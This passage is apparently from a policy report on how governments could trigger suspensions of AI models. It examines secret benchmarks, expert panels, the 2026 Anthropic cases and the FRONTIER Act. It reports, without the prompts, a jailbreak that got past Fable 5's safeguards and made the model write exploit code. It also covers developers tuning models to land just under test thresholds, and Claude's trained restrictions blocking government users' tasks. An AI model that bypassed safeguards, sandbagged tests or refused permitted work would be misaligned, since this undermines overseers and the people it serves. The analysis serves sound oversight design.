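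Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a narrower objection. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes him as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." At present the label does a developer little harm, so an official would gain little by applying it falsely. That would change if Congress or another agency attached a penalty to it. A company could then lose a contract, or permission to export a model, because of a test designed only to decide whom to ask for early access.

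The NSA also has an interest in the result. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If the director finds that a model meets the threshold, the government can ask for it a month early. The director could therefore lean towards that finding without a political motive, out of an honest belief that early access makes the country safer.

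The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. Agencies must also "maintain" the benchmark after developing it. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes this to mean that agencies will update the benchmark as models improve, and contrasts the secret test with the European Union's public criteria. Regular updates are sensible, but when the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell a routine update from a change aimed at one company.

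### What secrecy does to a test

If the institute in the Network Safety Act classified its networks, rules, threshold and scores, the Secretary could announce only that a model "meets the threshold", without telling the developer whether it had scored 30 or 90. Outsiders couldn't distinguish between picking the best of ten runs, allowing ten attempts and lowering the threshold. The Secretary wouldn't need those tricks, because it would be simpler to choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

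Secrecy also hides selective enforcement. A suspended company can't point out that a rival scored higher if it can't see the rival's score. According to a policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, developers cannot check whether the NSA treats them consistently under its benchmark. The memo also warns that the NSA could delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and that nobody with the right expertise would be in a position to notice.

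There is still a good case for hiding some of the test, partly because developers might train on published tasks. The developer of GLM-5.2 placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had written itself. Publishing realistic hacking tasks could also teach attackers new methods or reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

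The reasons for secrecy apply most strongly to the test tasks, and less to the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the margin of error or the list of companies tested. CAISI kept its own test private but still published its methods and error ranges. The government may share assessments with the developers that might game the threshold, which weakens even the argument for keeping the threshold secret. Secrecy would then mainly keep the assessments from outsiders who might catch an official cheating.

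A secret result can also become exaggerated as people repeat it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the NSA's director had said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) compares this with a milder account that a US official gave the Associated Press. The official said that agencies had tested the model on their own networks as an exercise and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them. Under a statute whose threshold is "can break into", that difference could determine whether Mythos meets the threshold, and the public has only a senator's recollection and one anonymous official's account to judge by.

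Warner used the story to argue for mandatory testing of all advanced models, not to punish Anthropic. But an official who wanted to punish the company could have repeated the dramatic version with little fear that anyone would publish the test report.

Some people who support the order also want outside checks. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from a think tank, welcomes the classified benchmark but sees no apparent role in it for independent evaluators. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, the federally funded research centres would keep full logs and report one of three results: the model exceeds the threshold, it does not, or the result is undetermined. With the third option, an official could not pass off an unclear result as a positive one without contradicting the report. The Federation's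 memo puts the first-year cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million.

### The fight to see the framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework setting out how developers would share their models. The White House said in early August that the framework was complete but would not publish it. The order makes only the benchmark and threshold secret, and observers had expected to read the rest. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

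Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft of the White House AI framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours large companies, since developers of open-source models were largely left out. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators then asked how far the industry had influenced it (Gold, October 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

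Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that every model passing through the review was subject to rules that nobody could examine in time. In mid-September the government sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

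On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long, and the government now claims a national-security exemption for it, although the official quoted in August had spoken as if it were unclassified. Another 28 records are notices to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government withheld these partly as confidential business information. It cited a draft executive order as its legal authority, but withheld that too. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

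Disclosure requests are slow even when nobody resists them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. A 180-day suspension would be almost over after that long. The Venezuela memo came out within a month, but the men had already been deported.

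### A panel to certify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft, with a great deal of money at stake, once planned to let experts settle whether AI had reached a stated level. OpenAI had long paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and the payments were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At first, OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened. An October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration.

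The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end its payments on its own. But the companies did not publish who would choose the members, what evidence they would see or how many would have to agree. A panel could measure "most economically valuable work" by tasks or by wages, and could require an AI to match the average worker or the best one. Each side would have had good reason to seek experts who preferred its interpretation.

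In April 2026 the companies announced that the payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap. This replaced an expert judgment with a date and a dollar limit, which neither side can easily dispute. A legislature can't set a date for a danger whose timing is unknown, but it can use fixed dates in other parts of a trigger, for example to end a suspension automatically.

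### Methods that limit discretion

Experts can judge well when someone checks their work. For a 2014 study, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were accurate overall, and the analysts tended to be less certain than their record justified. Several methods make a panel's judgment harder for an official to manipulate.

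The first way to manipulate an expert panel is to choose its members. Suppose 40 percent of qualified experts think a model is too dangerous to release. An official who picks five experts can easily get a panel that unanimously favors suspension. If a court draws the five at random, the chance of a majority for suspension is about 32 percent. But if the official can dissolve a panel and have another drawn, up to three in all, the chance of getting such a majority rises to 68 percent. Preventing this manipulation therefore requires fixed terms as well as random selection. Conflict-of-interest rules can undermine both safeguards if the official decides which ties are disqualifying. Many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that build them, so the official can use those ties to remove likely dissenters.

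Members can also write down their estimates separately before they talk. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This makes it harder for a senior member, or an official in the room, to sway the others. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model will help someone disable a power station within a year at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 90 percent, and the threshold is 25 percent. The average is 28 percent, so one extreme answer is enough to meet the threshold. The median is 15 percent, and an official would need three of the five answers to be above 25 percent to push it past the threshold.

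The expert who answered 90 may still be right, as the Energy Department's specialists were about the tubes. A panel should therefore publish every estimate, with reasons and, where safe, names. An official can then act on a minority view but can't present it as the panel's.

Scoring forecasts gives experts a reason to be honest. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 20 percent chance of happening. Reporting 20 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Reporting 60 percent to please an official gives 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32, which is twice as high. A single distorted forecast could look like bad luck, but an expert who regularly distorted forecasts would build up a visibly poor record.

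Scoring is limited because the most important forecasts may never be resolved. If the government suspends a model and no attack follows, nobody learns whether the model was harmless or the suspension worked. Panels can partly address this by also forecasting things that will soon be known, such as whether a second laboratory will reproduce a test result. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organisers already have. Whoever picks those questions can favour some experts over others, so an official with an interest in the finding shouldn't choose them.

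None of these methods stops officials from choosing the question a panel answers. If asked whether a model "could" help an attacker, five honest experts may all say yes, because a search engine could too. A statute can prevent this by specifying the question, including the kind of attacker, the period and the existing tools to compare the model with. The European Union's AI Act sets up a standing scientific panel that can alert regulators to risky models without waiting for an official to ask.

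## Two American cases from 2026

In 2026 the US government twice took severe action against Anthropic on national-security grounds. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree on a contract. In June the Commerce Department restricted the company's two newest models after Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on one of them. The June case is closer to a capability trigger because officials acted on evidence of what a model could do. Nobody has established that their reason was a pretext. The March case involved no capability measure, but the litigation over it shows what it takes to prove an official's motive.

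### The export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

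At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. The public had used Fable for three days before the ban.

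The government did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

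Outsiders could therefore identify only two of the five parts of a trigger, the finder and the power. They could not see the measure, the threshold or the record. If the finding was based on the 2018 law, it also needed little evidence, since "may involve" is close to "cannot be ruled out".

### What the Amazon report showed

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. The researchers used prompts that got past Fable's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Neither side disputes that the researchers found a jailbreak, but they disagree about how much it unlocked.

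Administration officials gave a more alarming account than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and said that the flaws were few, minor and already known.

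A test could settle this. Suppose Mythos completes 80 of 100 hacking tasks, and Fable with its safeguards working completes 5. If the Amazon technique raised Fable's score to 78, the officials would be right, and if it raised the score only to 8, Anthropic would be. Neither side's public account includes such a measurement.

Anthropic instead compared Fable with weaker models. On 12 June it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, had the level of ability shown in the report. By 30 June it had tested more models on the same flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

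If those results are right, the report was poor evidence that Fable added any danger. But they don't show that the jailbreak was harmless, because a flaw that Haiku can exploit is too easy a test to show how much more Fable could do. To show that it was harmless, someone would have to try the jailbreak on targets that only Mythos can break into. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the prompts or test results that would let others check.

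The word "jailbreak" also covers very different events. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets past them will usually get something harmless. It made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon technique only got through requests within that margin. If a statute let an official suspend any model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, a cautious developer would be more exposed than a careless one, because its safeguards block more harmless requests and so give users more to bypass. Anthropic also thinks that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. If that is right, every leading developer would be over the statute's threshold, and the official could choose whose models to suspend.

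According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so this would be a disagreement within one department. But Anthropic is the only source for this, and it did not say whether CAISI reached its view before or after 12 June. Strong safeguards can also have a serious flaw, so CAISI's reported view doesn't settle what the Amazon researchers found.

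### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials blamed the order on Anthropic's conduct as much as on the jailbreak. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest account the next day, presenting it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

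A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the request seriously, even though the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. The official also said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that the first call included only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

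The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. If a developer asks for details while keeping its model running, an official who believes the danger is urgent could honestly call that a refusal. In its statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and did not accuse officials of acting for political reasons. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law.

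Several important claims depend on one side's word:

| Claim | Who makes it | Response or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable | Sacks | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
| The jailbreak opened Mythos's full hacking abilities | Administration officials | Anthropic denies it |
| The government offered only verbal evidence | Anthropic | The government has not published its letter |
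| Weaker models found the same flaws | Anthropic | Others need the prompts to check |
| CAISI called the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Anthropic is the only source |
| Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos | One unnamed source, through Semafor | Anthropic says the White House never raised it in these talks |

The suspicion about China would explain why the order also covered Mythos. A bypass of Fable's safeguards is not an obvious reason to stop trusted organisations from using Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. The wider ban makes more sense if officials also feared that Chinese users had reached Mythos. In that case the jailbreak was only part of their reason, though that would not by itself make it a pretext.

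Some evidence suggests that the government singled Anthropic out. The company was suing the Pentagon at the time, and officials left GPT-5.5 on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could do what Fable had done. Just Security found it unclear why the government had acted only against Anthropic. But the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, as Sacks had said it would. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, and approved a broad release in July. Anthropic was therefore not the only company whose release the government restricted, although OpenAI received a request before its launch and Anthropic received an order afterwards.

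Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank strongly critical of the administration, did not allege that the action was a pretext. Its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. It argues that officials no longer deserve the benefit of the doubt, given their secrecy and record of retaliation. That is a good reason to demand the evidence, but it doesn't show why they acted on 12 June.

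### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic proposed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four parts:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do as much | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
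| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The two pairs can conflict, as they do for the Amazon technique. By Anthropic's account, it offered almost no capability gain. But a request to read some code and fix its flaws sounds easy to use, and it became easier to discover once Anthropic had described it in public. Suppose the technique scores 1, 2, 8 and 8 out of 10, and the threshold is 5. The average (4.75) and the lowest score (1) fall below the threshold, but the highest score (8) exceeds it. The June proposal did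 not include a formula for combining the scores, so an official who could choose one could reach either result.

Anthropic is an interested party. It published the scale on the day the government lifted the controls, and the first criterion matches its own defence that weaker models could do the same. The comparison also becomes more lenient over time. If several companies release models that are equally good at hacking and equally easy to jailbreak, each can cite the others' models and score low on capability gain, even though the public is in more danger.

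The scale would still make a pretext harder to sustain, because an official would have to say what a jailbreak added to existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helped, not just announce that someone had jailbroken a model. Developers and outside researchers could then test those claims. A law could also require officials to test comparison models themselves.

### The supply-chain designation

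The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over what the military could do with Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always banned the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

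In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called its concerns "understandable". He also gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

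Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

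| 2026 | Event | Days after 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the formal designations | 4 |
| 19 March | Anthropic receives the Pentagon's reasons | 20 |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks one designation and both bans | 27 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, refuses to suspend the other designation | 40 |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government retaliated unlawfully | 181 |
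| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2–1 | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

The March injunction, Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), did not require the Pentagon to buy anything and left it free to switch suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the same sort of harm differently. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case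 quickly. The supply-chain risk designation before them stayed in force while the case continued. Anthropic says the Pentagon's actions have cost it billions of dollars in business.

### How the motive came out

Lin found that the government had acted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. The strongest evidence was the government's own words and conduct.

The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Nothing in the record from before 2 March indicated that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic. This gap was part of the proof that the stated reason was contrived, because officials who really feared sabotage would probably have written something down before acting. In the census case, internal documents had exposed the contrived reason.

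The memo's main technical claim also failed, because it relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Anthropic showed that it had none, and the government backed away from the claim. The government's lawyers then argued that the company could build hidden restrictions into each new version before delivery. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing, reports that they described advanced AI as a "black box" that the Pentagon can't take apart and inspect like a rifle. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this was true of every AI developer, and that the change of argument was evidence of pretext. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The remaining issue was "trust", which, according to the memo, Anthropic had lost partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through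 the press".

Officials also kept trying to work with the company they called a threat. Hegseth's alternative plan, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, would have treated it as essential to national security. Just after the designation, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic "we are very close here". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, on the day government lawyers defended the designation in the D.C. Circuit, the administration was working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would behave this way.

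Officials who said nothing in public and wrote the memo first would have left much less evidence and been much harder to catch. Calvert (2026) points out in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that the Pentagon could simply have ended its contract with Anthropic. Instead, Trump and Hegseth publicly tied the punishment to the company's ideology and rhetoric.

### A second court saw the same dispute differently

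In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It found "ample support" for a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation abroad.

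Lin had considered similar incidents and found them weak evidence. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the version for national-security users. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Anthropic's lawyer said that one executive had asked another company a question about the military operation and that nobody had interfered. The government's lawyer argued that the question alone was alarming because the company's moral judgment might end up in a future model. Both courts knew that Anthropic placed limits on Claude, but they disagreed about whether those limits were the real reason for the designation.

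The wording of the law also mattered. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or control its use. Anthropic argued that this definition requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account from a technology trade association, the majority asked "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was targeting deceptive, deliberately subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a risk.

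The definition is so broad that an official can apply it without fabricating evidence. Anthropic openly restricts its product, so the Pentagon could support the finding with undisputed facts. An official could use a loosely worded capability trigger in the same way.

The litigation is unfinished. Lin's August ruling struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the ruling also covered final orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government had already appealed against the March injunction and was expected to appeal against the August ruling too, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. The other designation remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full court for a rehearing, arguing that the panel gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power"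 over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The cases under the six tests

| Test | Export controls, June | Supply-chain designation, March |
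|---|---|---|
| Who held the evidence? | Amazon and the government; Anthropic later reviewed the report | The Pentagon; Anthropic had its own emails and technical records |
| Could outsiders reproduce it? | Not while Fable was offline | There was no test to repeat, but judges could read the record |
| How many judgment calls? | What the jailbreak unlocked, how serious it was, and compared with what | Whether to trust the company, and what "manipulate" means |
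| What would a false finding cost? | An unpublished letter | A social-media post and a four-page memo |
| How fast could someone expose it? | Anthropic disputed it the same day and gave fuller results after 18 days | Anthropic saw the reasons after 20 days and won a final ruling after 181 |
| Did it separate leading developers? | No, if Anthropic's comparisons are right | Not on technical grounds |

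In principle, the evidence in June was much easier to check than the Pentagon's motive. Anthropic compared Fable with GPT-5.5 in hours, whereas a final ruling on the motive took six months. If the government had made a precise written claim, for example that the technique gave Fable users everything Mythos could do, Anthropic and CAISI could have tested it within days. But the government's letter contained no details, so Anthropic had to guess which report it was answering.

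The order also made outside checks harder. After 12 June, independent researchers could not test the jailbreak on Fable and could at most try the technique on other companies' models. A suspension under the Network Safety Act would have the same effect unless the law preserved access for independent testers.

Technical claims were useful in the March case too, even though the designation did not depend on how capable Claude was. In April the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker connects this question with Lin's finding that the company had no access to deployed models. The government dropped its claim about access after delivery, which was specific enough to disprove. Its claim about hidden restrictions before delivery remained because nobody can inspect a large model well enough to rule them out.

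Speed matters more than who eventually wins in court. The June order lasted 18 days, while it took 27 days to get even a temporary injunction in the March case. At that pace, a government could impose a short ban, get what it wanted and lift the ban before any judge examined its reasons. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and a significant amount of computing for testing and research. Anthropic said these commitments partly continued earlier work, so they don't prove that the government used the ban to extract them, but an official acting on a pretext could hope for a similar result.

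## How laws and bills combine several measures

US officials acted against Anthropic in 2026 under laws that Congress had written for exports and military purchasing. Several newer laws and bills would give a government powers designed for AI, and most combine multiple conditions for using those powers. An official must satisfy every condition if the text joins them with "and", but only the easiest one if it joins them with "or".

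The European Union's AI Act is the only text discussed here that is in force. None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, with Representative Lori Trahan as co-lead. LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the last action. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By December, Trahan had a revised version that Obernolte had not formally joined, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).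 The revised version would still set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July text details how this blocking power could work.

Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, its release, or the developer's own use of it. The Secretary could do so only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the Secretary found that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

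The compute threshold is the harder one to manipulate. Officials could raise it but never lower it, so they couldn't change it to cover a company just below. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. Officials could still exempt a favoured company by raising the threshold above its model's compute.

This compute threshold could also block a justified order. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the bill might not cover some of the most capable models in the world. A Secretary who wanted to cover one would have to interpret the compute count broadly. The bill counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes that a developer makes to an existing model. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then upgrades it three times, using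 10²⁵ each time, a natural reading of the bill gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which crosses the threshold although no single run did. The bill's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, which the European Commission's guidelines cover, so the Secretary would have more freedom to decide whether to count them.

The second condition leaves officials a lot of discretion because the bill doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. The bill defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If analysts put the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack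 at 1 in 500 over the next year, one Secretary could call that risk material and another could dismiss it, or the same Secretary could decide differently for different companies.

The word "imminent" adds little restriction. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm itself need not be. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years arguably presents a risk today. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office (2026) repeats the definition and describes it as the "predicate for emergency orders". A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a Secretary could act on the broader definition before the court ruled.

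The bill also limits which comparisons help a developer. It excludes risks from information that is already available in much the same form, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer could point to a textbook or a search engine but not to a rival's chatbot. In June Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do what Fable had done, and this exclusion would not have covered that defence. Anthropic could have tried citing another clause, which counts help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available". The Secretary could reply that Congress was unlikely to have ruled out comparisons with AI models in one clause and allowed them in another.

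The limit is reasonable because developers could otherwise excuse their models by citing one another's. But it makes selective enforcement easier, since the Secretary could suspend one of four equally dangerous models without having to explain why the other three were not suspended.

### What the Commerce Secretary would have to write down

To make a full finding, the Secretary would have to state the facts and main reasons in writing. A technical assessment is necessary only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding", and the emergency section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any. A Secretary who had already published a careful testing method would have to apply it, but one who had published nothing could rely on a letter from another company or a classified briefing.

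The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new officer whom the Secretary appoints, but would not need that officer's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for creating this office only through a definition and never mentioning CAISI, the department's existing testing centre. By contrast, another draft bill authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and special powers to hire technical experts. An office with few experts would be slow to write testing methods, and until it had written them, the Secretary could act without an assessment. The safeguard could therefore be missing because of a lack of staff as easily as because of bad faith.

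Under the bill, the Under Secretary would license outside auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers. An auditor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without such a referral or against the auditors' advice. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, and an official could often claim this about an auditor that kept clearing a company the official wanted to restrict. The public couldn't get the auditors' assessments through records requests, so outsiders would struggle to learn that a suspended model had received a better report than its rivals.

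### Acting before the finding

A provisional order would be the easiest to issue on a pretext, because the Secretary could base it on a "preliminary determination" without a technical assessment, even if published methods exist. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip both by stating in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait.

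| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for a decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The hearing is the best protection in this part of the bill. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the Secretary had relied on the best of ten test runs, the developer could ask about the other nine. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer and take 30 days to decide. Even if the developer asked for a hearing on the first day, the order could last more than five weeks.

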